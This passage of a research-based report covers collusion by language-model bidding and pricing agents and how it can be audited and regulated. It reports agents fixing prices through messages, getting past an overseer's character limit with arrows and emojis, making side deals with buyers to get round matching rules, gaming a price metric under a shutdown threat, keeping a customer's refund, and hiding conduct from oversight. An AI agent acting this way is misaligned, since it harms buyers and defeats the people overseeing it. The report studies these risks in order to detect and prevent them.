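In an early experiment from March 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*) had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in repeated first-price auctions. Both bidders valued the item equally, and each run lasted 300 auctions. All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit and to try many strategies. In 12 runs, the instructions added that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when the agent wins. In the other 12, they added that higher bids make winning more likely. Both statements are true, and neither mentions cooperating with the rival.

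Each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with the one-sentence reminder about payments and 0.6% with the reminder about winning. Somebody always wins the item, so the seller receives its value minus the two agents' profits, which is 77% of the value with the payment reminder and 99% with the winning reminder.

The GPT-4 agents learned the minimum winning bid after every auction. That information restored competition between Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners, but the GPT-4 agents still bid low.

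In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated a related pricing game with a newer model, GPT-5.2, but they have not repeated the auctions. Two sellers run by the model set prices in 21 runs of 300 periods each. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 if one owner controlled both firms. That is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, although profits were only 43% of the way to the monopoly level. High prices therefore occur with a newer model too, but the 77% figure may not still hold.

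The pricing game also shows that the agents' written plans affect what they do. Each GPT-4 agent left notes for its next turn. The researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the change.

Rewording agents' instructions can fail to lower prices, even when theory predicts that it should. In theory, firms that care less about the future find it harder to sustain high prices, so Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits to late ones. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for a Better Understanding of Algorithmic Collusion*, ran a two-firm pricing simulation in English and in Portuguese and found that the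 choice of language influenced the outcome.

### What sellers did with a message channel

In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks, the lowest prices they will accept. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated one with five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could trade one lot, and matched pairs traded at the price halfway between their bid and ask. In the main tests, the sellers used GPT-4.1, and each could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

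Some sessions added an overseer agent that read the messages. Sellers received a warning that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. If the overseer gave their messages its worst score, all sellers were limited to five characters per message from then on. In other sessions, the chief executive warned the seller in a note that management was tracking the average price of its closed trades and would decommission the seller if margins were poor.

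| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate number of trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and executive's note | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and note | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column divides the profit by the average margin over $80, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that talking did not raise sellers' profits because sellers who could talk held out for higher prices and sold less. Each lost trade also wasted the $20 difference between what the metal cost and what it was worth.

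Ten sessions with messages and ten without are too few to be sure that messages alone raised the price, and the differences in profit could easily be due to chance. The effects of the overseer and the executive's note on price are much clearer. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five lots on offer and five wanted, any price between $80 and $100 would balance the market. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than how far prices were from $90.

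The executive's note is a clear case of metric gaming. It scored sellers on their average price, which rose by almost $6, but profit, the company's stated goal, did not rise. The note also cancelled the overseer's effect, since the price was about $96 with or without one.

*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller market with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Any agent could message any other. The instructions set a goal of maximum profit and explained how to send messages, but not what to use them for. The model o3 then read the logs and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, and was 51% for o3 itself. Sellers proposed minimum prices, asked others not to undercut them, and took turns winning.

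These percentages measure what agents wrote, not what buyers paid. The post gives no prices from a market without messages, so it cannot show how much the schemes cost anyone. The scoring also looks severe, since one log with a score of 10 includes a proposal to ask at least $66 for something that cost $65. The scores are also not independent, because the model graded its own games.

When the experimenters blocked messages between sellers, some sellers made arrangements with buyers instead. In one case, a seller asked $14 and told a buyer to bid $50, so that they would trade at $32. If the market pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks, this gives both of them priority in matching, at the same price as two honest offers of $32. The arrangement went beyond ordinary price negotiation because it got around the matching rule.

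Human bidders also collude. *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (Agranov and Yariv, 2017) found that in one-shot laboratory auctions, talking alone lowered prices by a limited amount. When bidders could also pay each other, more than 70% of the auctions ended at about the minimum price. An agent with access to a payment tool may therefore need closer supervision than one that can only talk.

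Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, offers evidence from outside auctions. Its Vending-Bench simulation scores an agent only on its bank balance after a simulated year of running vending machines. In early 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. In a version with competing machines, the agent persuaded its rivals to fix prices. The agent was taking literally an instruction to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so the results do not show how it would behave under a more careful instruction.

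### Whether anyone enforces the cartel

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment by forcing one firm to undercut the other, as the electricity study in the previous section did. They copy a simulated market mid-run and force the price cut for one period in the copy only. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that punishes will also cut its price in the copy but stay at 1.81 in the original. Both markets use the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's price is a response to the forced cut.

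The researchers used the test to find out what reinforcement learning teaches a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, about pricing. The answer depended on its training partner:

- Trained against copies of itself, the model learned to add a fixed markup to its costs and ignored its rival. Profits stayed close to the competitive level.
- Trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. Two such agents earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, but neither responded to a 10% cut, so cheating would have paid.
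- Trained against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match cuts. Two of these agents earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, and a 10% cut lost money. This kind of enforcement appeared in four of nine training runs, and even then cuts of up to 5% still paid.

The last two pairs can't be distinguished by their prices or profits. But an outsider will gain by undercutting the pair that ignores price cuts, while the other pair will retaliate. The result also matters for anyone who trains a bidding agent against simulated rivals. Practising against a cheating rival taught this agent the behaviour that can hold a cartel together, even though such practice seems like good preparation.

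Of the nine models tested in the pricing game with only instructions, GPT-5.2 was the only one that punished rivals. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, while a firm maximising its current profit would have matched just over a third of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Agents' messages were an even less reliable sign of collusion. In a trading market, agents built on Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80% of their messages, but none threatened a rival or responded when one deviated.

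Language models can follow a punishment strategy if the instructions describe one. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource over ten rounds. Each agent's share equals its share of the total bids, and the whole resource is worth 2 to either of them, so an agent that bids x against a rival's bid of y earns

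2x/(x + y) − x.

If each agent maximises its own profit in a single round, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9, while the seller's revenue drops from 1.0 to 0.2. The agents cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2 early on and moved towards the best joint outcome.

However, the prompt had given the agents the plan. It explained why low bids would help both sides, set "low-bid cooperation" as the goal, and advised matching low bids and punishing high ones. Agents told only to maximise profit over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first moves. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can carry out such a plan, but not that they would come up with it themselves.

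Agents can also coordinate when the prompt contains no plan and they exchange no messages. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studies repeated Dutch auctions in which language models decide when to accept a payout that a platform posts. The models held out for payouts above the competitive level when there were few bidders, but competed again when there were more.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

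*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested several ways to stop pairs of agents that had already begun to collude. Their task was to check code rather than bid. Each agent reviewed a program and then accepted or rejected its partner's review. The rules allowed acceptance only if the partner had sent a complete log, but the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and messages were limited to 200, so only rejection followed the rules. However, agents were rewarded for judging their partner's work correctly, which usually meant accepting it.

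Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and replayed it with one change at a time. He used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later rounds that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
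| Unexplained penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ended and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents that had never received the reward did not collude, so the reward started the collusion and the agents' record of past rounds kept it going.

Replacing one agent helped only if the reward had also ended. In that case, the newcomer rejected everything, but the remaining agent still accepted 56% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon began accepting too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new.

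Removing the conflict between the rule and the reward worked best. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, the agents read them and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. For a bidding agent, the equivalent is to correct a score that rewards breaking a limit, such as the penalty in AuctionNet, instead of punishing the agent for each violation.

"Collusion" may be a harsh word for ignoring a rule that nobody could satisfy, and Cahyono himself calls the initial behaviour a reasonable adaptation. He also tried the experiment in two simulated markets, but it did not work there because new agents had no competitive behaviour to return to. This suggests that wiping an agent's memory may not restore competition in a market.

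### Whether the experiments overstate the risk

There are good reasons to discount these results. Some of the prompts pushed agents towards the behaviour under study, most obviously Yao and colleagues' plan and the executive's threat. In the LessWrong simulation, agents were told that risk checks were somebody else's job. An open channel to competitors is also a hint to collude, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, because it has little other use. Most ad auctions have sealed bids, many bidders and no way for rivals' agents to talk. Agents that write about price-fixing also often fail to make money from it or to defend it.

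These points weaken the evidence about explicit cartels more than the evidence about high prices or low bids. Fish and colleagues' agents had no way to communicate and were given no suggestion to cooperate. The same was true of the bidders in the Dutch auctions, according to the summary of that study. Harm also doesn't require a successful cartel. In the double auction, the sellers who communicated seem to have gained nothing, but buyers still faced higher asks and probably made fewer trades.

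On this evidence, agents are unlikely to form a cartel spontaneously in a large ad auction where they cannot contact each other. A cartel is a realistic possibility where a few agents meet repeatedly and can exchange messages, as in negotiated ad deals or small wholesale markets. Sensitivity to wording is the more general problem because it affects any agent that takes written instructions, including one that only sets targets for an autobidder.

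### Controls and the evidence for them

Careful instructions are worth writing but are not a sufficient safeguard. In the experiments above, changes in wording raised some bids and lowered others, and the instruction to discount the future had no effect. Cahyono cites a 2026 study of simulated firms in which a written ban did not reliably prevent collusion, while an enforced rule did. An operator should remove threats and phrases such as "whatever it takes", and score the agent on profit instead of average price. It should then test several wordings in every language the agent will use, because an agent is not yet dependable if a harmless change of phrase moves its bids by a fifth.

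Blocking messages between competitors has little downside and removes the easiest way to form an explicit agreement. It did not clearly lower prices in the double auction, though, and agents can coordinate through bids alone. Shortening messages is a poor substitute, because sellers under the five-character limit sent arrows, tildes and emojis to suggest where prices should go. Prices fell with the overseer, but Agrawal and colleagues introduced it together with the warning and the limit, so it is unclear which of them worked. A block on messages should also cover payments between bidders and private deals with the other side of the market. An auctioneer can also publish less about individual bids, since cooperation in Yao and colleagues' larger groups broke down when agents saw only the total.

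A memory reset usually has to be complete to stop collusion. In Cahyono's tests, agents that lost only their chat, their private notes or the reasons for past verdicts kept colluding in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted material. Even after a full reset, all 15 DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five rounds when the reward stayed the same. Repeated resets can also make an agent worse at setting prices. When Fish and colleagues erased a GPT-4 agent's notes after every period, it found the best price for a firm without rivals in 6 of 12 runs, down from 12 of 12. An operator should therefore correct the score first and then reset the agent once.

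Using models from separate vendors seems to give little protection against collusion, and the evidence for adding bidders is stronger. In the double auction, a mixture of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at $89.37, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In Cahyono's tests, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs after a newcomer from a different vendor joined an agent that had already colluded. When both agents were new, the same mixtures of models colluded in 38 of 90 runs.

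Human approval of changed targets is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested logging, requests to revise, and vetoes on language models that set prices. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, and a request to revise brought DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three kinds of oversight and tended to price just under whatever limit it met. The agents' private notes, public justifications and formal disclosures did not reliably reveal what they were doing.

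A person approving a new target should see the old target, the new one and the results so far, and should not rely on the agent's explanation. The threshold for approval should apply to the total change since a person last approved the target. If it applies to each change separately and is set at 10%, an agent can almost double a target CPA without approval by raising it 9% eight times. The approvals also need a permanent record. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer would need to reconstruct a trading agent's decision, and human interventions rank eighth of the ten by how often studies record them.

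## Auditing bidding data for suppressed competition

An agent's account of its own bids may be unreliable, but an auditor can check its bids, wins and payments. In a first-price auction, agents that hold their bids down together pass up profitable bids. This pattern is detectable in the data and is much better evidence of suppressed competition than the level of the bids.

### Why low bids prove little

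Low bids can have innocent causes. Agents may be pacing tight budgets, as in Rawat's simulations, or may have stopped experimenting too soon. They may also face few rivals. If an item is worth $10 to a bidder in a first-price auction, and each rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $10, the best bid under standard theory is $5 against one rival and $8 against four.

An auditor could model the market, calculate the competitive bids and flag any bids below them. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) objects that such methods rely on bidders following the model perfectly. Any small mistake by a bidder or by whoever built the model can look like collusion.

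### Calibrated regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that works without a model of the rivals. They designed it for sellers who post prices and count a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces. A seller that keeps its price high as part of a collusive scheme fails the audit because it could earn more right away by undercutting.

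The audit measures calibrated regret. The auditor groups the rounds by the action the agent took, finds the one alternative that would have earned most in each group, adds up the gains and divides by the number of rounds. For a bidder with value v in T first-price auctions, this is

(1/T) × Σ_b max_b′ Σ_t [(v − b′) × win_t(b′) − (v − b) × win_t(b)],

where the last sum covers the auctions in which the agent bid b, and win_t(b′) is 1 if a bid of b′ would have won auction t and 0 otherwise. The more common measure, external regret, compares the agent's total earnings with those of the best single bid.

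Suppose an agent values each item at $10 and can bid $2, $4 or $6. In 12 of 36 auctions, an outsider bids $5, and the agent bids $6 and wins. In the other 24, the agent and its only rival both bid $2. A coin toss settles each tie, and the agent wins half of these items.

| Bid made | Auctions | Profit earned | Profit with $2 | Profit with $4 | Profit with $6 | Gain from best switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
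| $2 | 24 | $96 | $96 | $144 | $96 | $48 |
| $6 | 12 | $48 | $0 | $0 | $48 | $0 |
| Total | 36 | $144 | $96 | $144 | $144 | $48 |

No single bid would have earned more than $144, so external regret is zero. Calibrated regret is $1.33 per auction, because the agent would have earned $48 more over the 36 auctions by bidding $4 whenever it bid $2. The agent competes with the outsider but holds back against its usual rival, and only calibrated regret reveals the difference. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example, with a seller that can recognise low-value customers, to argue that external regret is too weak for an audit.

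### The audit step by step

The table relies on knowing what every other bid would have earned. A seller usually sees only the sales at the price it charged, so the 2024 audit has to estimate the rest:

1. **Keep records.** In every round, the algorithm logs the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the resulting sales. It has to give every price some chance.
2. **Estimate the missing outcomes.** The auditor divides the observed sales by the probability of the price drawn, and enters zero for the other prices. For a bidder, a win with a bid that had a 10% chance counts as ten wins. This is right on average but noisy. If the agent above had tried $4 with a 10% chance in the 24 auctions against its usual rival, the estimate could easily have been 10 or 40 wins instead of 24.
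3. **Pick the most favourable cost.** The auditor does not know the seller's cost, so it calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure.
4. **Add a margin of error and compare.** The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. The margin is larger if the algorithm seldom tried some prices.

With enough data, the audit has at most an α chance of failing a seller whose true regret is at most r, and at most an α chance of passing a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost. A seller whose regret is between r and 2r may pass or fail.

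Enough data means

T ≥ 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × top price/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of prices and π is the lowest probability that the algorithm gives to any of them. With three prices, α at 5%, r at 5% of the top price and π at 1%, this comes to about 430 million. A few dozen rounds are hopeless. Over 36 rounds, even with π at 10%, the margin of error is about 19 times the top price, so nobody could pass.

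The experiments also cost money. An algorithm that picks one of three prices at random in 3% of rounds, giving each a 1% chance, can lose up to 3% of the top price per round on average.

### What carries over from prices to bids

Most of the method applies to bidding if the bidder's value replaces the seller's cost. Hartline and colleagues build on a 2015 method by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos for inferring ad buyers' values from their bids. Bids even have an advantage, because if the platform reports the minimum winning bid, an auditor of a first-price auction can calculate what every alternative bid would have earned, as in the table, without estimates or experiments.

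However, the audit result depends heavily on the item's unknown value, v. In the 36 auctions, regret per auction is |v − 6|/3 dollars, which is $1.33 for a value of $10 but zero for a value of $6. With r at $0.50, the agent passes if its regret is at most $1. An auditor who knows that the item is worth at least $9.50 calculates regret of at least $1.17 and fails the agent, while an auditor who considers $8 plausible calculates $0.67 and passes it.

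An auditor has to see the agent's budget as well as its bids, because a limited budget can be a legitimate reason for the same low bids. The agent spent $96. If that was its whole budget, it could not have done better, because bidding $4 in the 24 auctions would have used up the $96, left nothing for the other 12, and earned the same $144 profit. If its budget was $500, pacing does not explain the low bids.

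The audit needs two more changes for advertising. It treats the seller's cost as fixed, but the value of an ad changes with every impression. For an autobidder, the auditor can treat the bid multiplier as the action and the value of a sale as the unknown. The audit also scores profit, so a value maximiser that overpays on purpose will show regret. Reporting the gains from higher and lower bids separately helps, because suppressed competition shows up as missed gains from bidding more.

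The method has a more serious gap in second-price auctions, where two agents that take turns winning gain almost nothing by breaking the pattern (see the section on auction rules). They therefore have little or no regret, and both pass the audit even though together they deprive the seller of competition.

### Auditing agents that never try some bids

The 2024 audit excludes any algorithm that never uses some of the available prices. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop this exclusion, because a shop may want to use only prices that end in .99. They assume an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller was using in that round, or would have been certain to sell if there was no lower price in use. The result is the pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the data.

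For bids, the rule is reversed, so the auditor assumes that an untried bid would win as often as the next higher bid the agent used. If the auditor of the 36 auctions had only the agent's own results, it would have to assume that $2 might have beaten the outsider, because the agent never bid less than $6 in them. Pessimistic regret would be $2.67 per auction, twice the true figure. This rule therefore lets the auditor test an agent that avoids some bids, but the agent may fail because there is too little evidence that it needed to bid as much as it did.

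The paper proves that no method that reliably catches persistent regret can pass more sellers than this one. The formula for the number of rounds stays the same, except that π now covers only the prices in use. If a seller cannot supply its probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears over a short period, provided the algorithm changes slowly. Estimating them requires even more data.

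The refinement does not solve the problem of unknown costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, which usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, double the example threshold of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. A regulator who considers 0.30 plausible would therefore pass a seller whose price is a fifth above the competitive level, even though the seller gave its algorithm the true cost. The simulation ran for a million rounds, but the formula requires hundreds of trillions for the guarantee to hold with these settings, so the result is evidence about the estimate, not the formal test.

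An algorithm that optimises badly fails the audit even if it isn't colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. Such failures are harder to accept when bidders have budgets, because Yang, Kumar and Kroer proved that no fast method can guarantee low regret for all of those bidders at once.

The 2025 paper also strengthens the case against auditing with external regret. It constructs a market in which one seller steers another into charging high prices in a sizeable share of the rounds. The second seller uses a common type of learner, which stops choosing prices that have earned poorly on average. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, yet their external regret shrinks to zero. At least one of them must still have calibrated regret, so an audit has to cover every seller to be sure of catching the scheme.

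### Learners that avoid dominated actions

A designer can also choose a learner that will not collude. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) call an action dominated if some other action would have earned more in nearly every round so far. For example, a price of $9 is dominated if $8 would have earned more in 990 of 1,000 rounds. A domination-avoiding agent almost never takes such actions.

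They prove that when all the sellers in a standard pricing game use such agents, prices end up close to the competitive level. For example, suppose two sellers have no costs, every customer buys from one of them, and a seller that charges p against a rival's q gets a share of

1/(1 + e^(p − q)).

The competitive price is $2. If neither seller can charge more than $10, a price of $8.05 earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival charges, so both learn to stay at or below $8.05. Once they do, $6.37 earns more than any higher price, so the limit falls to $6.37, then to $4.99, and so on down to $2. The sellers learn to avoid very low prices in the same way. With prices in 10-cent steps, both end up within 20 cents of the competitive price in almost every round.

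Low external regret does not give this protection. In this kind of market, where customers cannot decline to buy, Nisan and Zerah construct learners with vanishing external regret that reach arbitrarily high prices. External regret compares totals, so good rounds can make up for bad ones, whereas domination-avoidance depends on how often an alternative would have beaten each action.

The broad class of domination-avoiding algorithms includes multiplicative weights, every algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret, and the type of learner that a rival can steer. Steering doesn't contradict the guarantee, which requires every seller to be domination-avoiding, because the rival doing the steering need not be. Q-learning that gives weight to future profit falls outside the class because it can give up profit now to avoid a price war later, which a domination-avoiding agent cannot do. An agent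 with memory still qualifies if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each situation it remembers.

The guarantee does not extend to every auction, because all losing bids earn the same zero. Suppose two agents value an item at $10 and can bid $2, $4 or $6. If both always bid $6, each earns $2 on average. If both bid $2 in half of the auctions and both bid $6 in the other half, each earns $3 on average. No fixed bid would have earned more than $3 on average, so external regret is zero. The $4 bid does not strictly dominate the $2 bid, since both lose whenever the rival bids $6. Calibrated regret is $1 per auction, because $4 would have done better every time the agent bid $2. Calibrated regret is the safest of the three measures for auctions.

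### Coordinated bids in search advertising

An agency that bids for competing advertisers can easily save them money by lowering one client's bid to reduce what another pays. In the first section's search auction, bids of $10, $6 and $2 per click competed for two spaces. If one agency controls the top two bids, it can cut the $6 bid to $2.01. That client still gets the lower space for $2 per click, while the top client pays $2.01 per click instead of $6 and saves $399 on 100 clicks. The second client loses nothing by bidding less, so a regret audit of its bids does not detect the change.

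Research on such agencies has mostly modelled what they could do and what it would cost the platform. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (2022) predicts that AI will help agencies find the best collusive bids. It cites a 2020 study by Decarolis and colleagues, which found that in simple settings with an agency, the generalised second-price auction raises less revenue and is less efficient than VCG, a truthful auction for several ad spaces.

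A platform can look for suppressed competition by comparing an advertiser's bids before and after it joins an agency that already serves a rival. A fall in bids alone does not prove suppression, since the agency may just be better at choosing searches. A fall is more suspicious if it occurs only on searches where the two clients compete.

Another test is to predict each bid from what everyone could observe, such as the search query and the time of day, and check whether the unexplained parts of two advertisers' bids move together. *Hypothesis Testing Approach* reports that earlier studies of known cartels found that collusion made bids less aggressive and more correlated. Coordination can also produce a negative correlation. In the arrangement that Guan and colleagues studied, only the client with the highest value bids, so the warning sign is a pair of close competitors who rarely enter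 the same auction.

Correlation between bids is weak evidence of collusion because independent bidders react to the same events. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured this correlation in 24 days of auctions among firms that assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Ordinary pairs of bidders were so correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above about 0.5. A longer record does not lower that threshold, because the correlation among honest bidders is real and not a sampling error.

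### What the law requires

Under US law, bid suppression without an agreement is generally not illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute, covers agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement, so plaintiffs who rely on circumstantial evidence need "plus factors". Courts look for a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, or evidence of a traditional conspiracy. Two agents that settle on $1 bids by trial and error would probably not break this law. A failed regret audit shows that a bidder passed up profit, which could support a claim that it acted against its own interest but would not establish an agreement.

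Buyers who do agree to hold down bids can face criminal charges. In August 2026, the US Justice Department announced that a manager at a cattle-breeding firm had pleaded guilty to conspiring to rig bids at cattle auctions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). Unlike learning algorithms that bid without communicating, language-model agents that exchange messages, like those in the previous section, could leave evidence of such an agreement.

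The harder cases involve competitors that use the same software. In July 2026, the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) revived a lawsuit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. The guests who sued allege that the hotels fed private prices and occupancy figures into one company's pricing software, knowing that their rivals did the same, and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. They also allege that by 2022 the hotels were renting 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charging 25% more for them. The court decided only that these claims, if true, make an agreement plausible. In 2025, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about the same software company. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in April 2026.

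The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among the courts that a claim can survive early dismissal only if competitors contributed sensitive private data that the software pooled to make its recommendations. In September, Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, advised companies to find out whether their pricing tools pool competitors' private data. He also noted that in a criminal case the government has to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

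The California Legislature's *AB 325*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy. It also bans coercing anyone to adopt a price or commercial term that such an algorithm recommends. An algorithm is common if it has at least two users and draws on competitors' data, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that rule out independent action, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

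These cases and the California law focus on sellers' prices, and it is uncertain how courts would apply them to ad bids. An agency that uses competing clients' private data to set all their bids seems to face more legal risk than separate advertisers whose agents never share data. Hartline and colleagues propose requiring every pricing algorithm to pass a regret audit, which would cover collusion without an agreement, but this is not current law.

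### An audit checklist

For each auction, the log should contain the predicted value, the multiplier, the bid, the result, the payment and the minimum winning bid. If the agent chooses bids at random, the log should also contain their probabilities. The auditor also needs the budgets and targets in force at the time, any messages the agent sent, and the name of whoever controls the account. An advertiser can supply most of this for its own agent, but only the platform can compare bidders.

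| Test | Sign that calls for further inquiry |
|---|---|
| Compare spending with the budget | Bids stay low although money is left over |
| Calculate calibrated regret, with higher and lower bids separate | The agent repeatedly misses gains from bidding more |
| Repeat the calculation for a range of values | Regret is low only at values that the advertiser's sales records contradict |
| Count how often another bid would have earned more | The agent keeps using a bid that an alternative beats nearly every time |
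| Compare bids before and after two rivals share an agency | Bids fall only where the two compete |
| Compare the unexplained parts of pairs of bids | They move together much more than those of bidders known to be independent |

The budget comparison comes first because it is easy to run and can rule out a common innocent explanation. None of the signs proves that competition was suppressed. A pass on the regret audits applies only to the period in the log, because they test an agent's past behavior and its code might behave differently later.

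An audit of a single bidder cannot show whether its bids move together with someone else's. Suppose two bidders each bid $4 half the time and $6 half the time. If they choose independently, the higher bid averages $5.50. If they always choose the same amount, it averages $5.00, and the seller loses an average of 50 cents per auction even though each bidder's own record looks the same. Xu and colleagues prove that when bids are linked this way, a test of one bidder's history flags that bidder no more often than it would an honest one, however long the history is.

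Bids can be correlated without anyone intending it. In tests with 20 language models, two agents built on the same model had a small correlation of 0.053 in the unexplained part of their bids, while agents built on different models had almost none. One firm may also lawfully run several accounts whose bids look like those of conspirators. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to distinguish such accounts from conspirators. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Grouping them by operator more than tripled the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration equal to the sum of squared market shares.

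## Checking the auctioneer and its own bidding agent

The audits in the previous section require the platform's records of bids and payments. But investors judge the platform on its revenue, so it has an interest in high prices, which cut into the advertiser's profit. On the largest ad platforms, one company runs the auction, predicts what each ad is worth, supplies the autobidder and reports how many sales followed.

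The two goals are usually compatible, because advertisers who make money buy more ads. They conflict when an advertiser is willing to pay more than competition requires. Suppose an advertiser gives the platform's autobidder a target CPA of $10, and competition sets the price of every available sale at $6. The platform could collect some of the $4 difference by raising the auction's prices. If it charged $10 per sale, the campaign report would still show that the autobidder had met its target.

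Poulain, in *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*, sees no reason to expect a platform's system to favour the advertiser when their interests diverge. Poulain works for an advertising agency, which sells the independent judgement that the article recommends. But according to PPC Land, a federal court found that Google had raised text-ad prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary auction noise. In September 2025, the court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

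### How a soft reserve changes the price

Suppose two advertisers bid $10 and $6 for one space, and the platform describes the auction as second-price. The winner expects to pay $6. An ordinary or "hard" reserve determines which bids can win, but a soft reserve changes only what the winner pays. By PPC Land's description, the charge is

min(winning bid, max(runner-up's bid, soft reserve)).

A soft reserve of $9 makes the winner pay $9, and a soft reserve of $12 makes it pay its own $10 bid. A platform that sets the soft reserve after seeing the bids can charge the winner any price from $6 to $10.

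In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid but sees only the charge. If it bid $10 and was charged $9, a rival may have bid $9, or the auctioneer may have inflated the price. Even a $10 charge could be correct, since a rival may have tied with it, so the winner cannot tell from one auction whether the auctioneer followed the rules. Economists call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by breaking its own rules in ways that no bidder can detect. Akbarpour and Li showed in 2020 that a sealed-bid second-price auction is not credible. In a first-price auction, the winner can check the charge because it should equal its own bid.

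Collecting bids through a series of questions does not necessarily stop a seller from overcharging. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) shows that, under certain privacy rules, a seller that learns a bidder's value early can work out the bidder's truthful answers to later questions. It can then charge more without contradicting anything the bidder has seen. A platform that supplies the autobidder knows the bidder's values from the start, because it estimates them itself.

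An agent that relies on the second-price description bids its full value. If the space is worth $10 to its advertiser and the soft reserve is $12, the agent wins but pays $10 and gains nothing. A bid of $6.01 would have gained $3.99. The agent has no reason to bid lower, because it interprets the high charge as a sign of a strong rival.

### The case against Amazon

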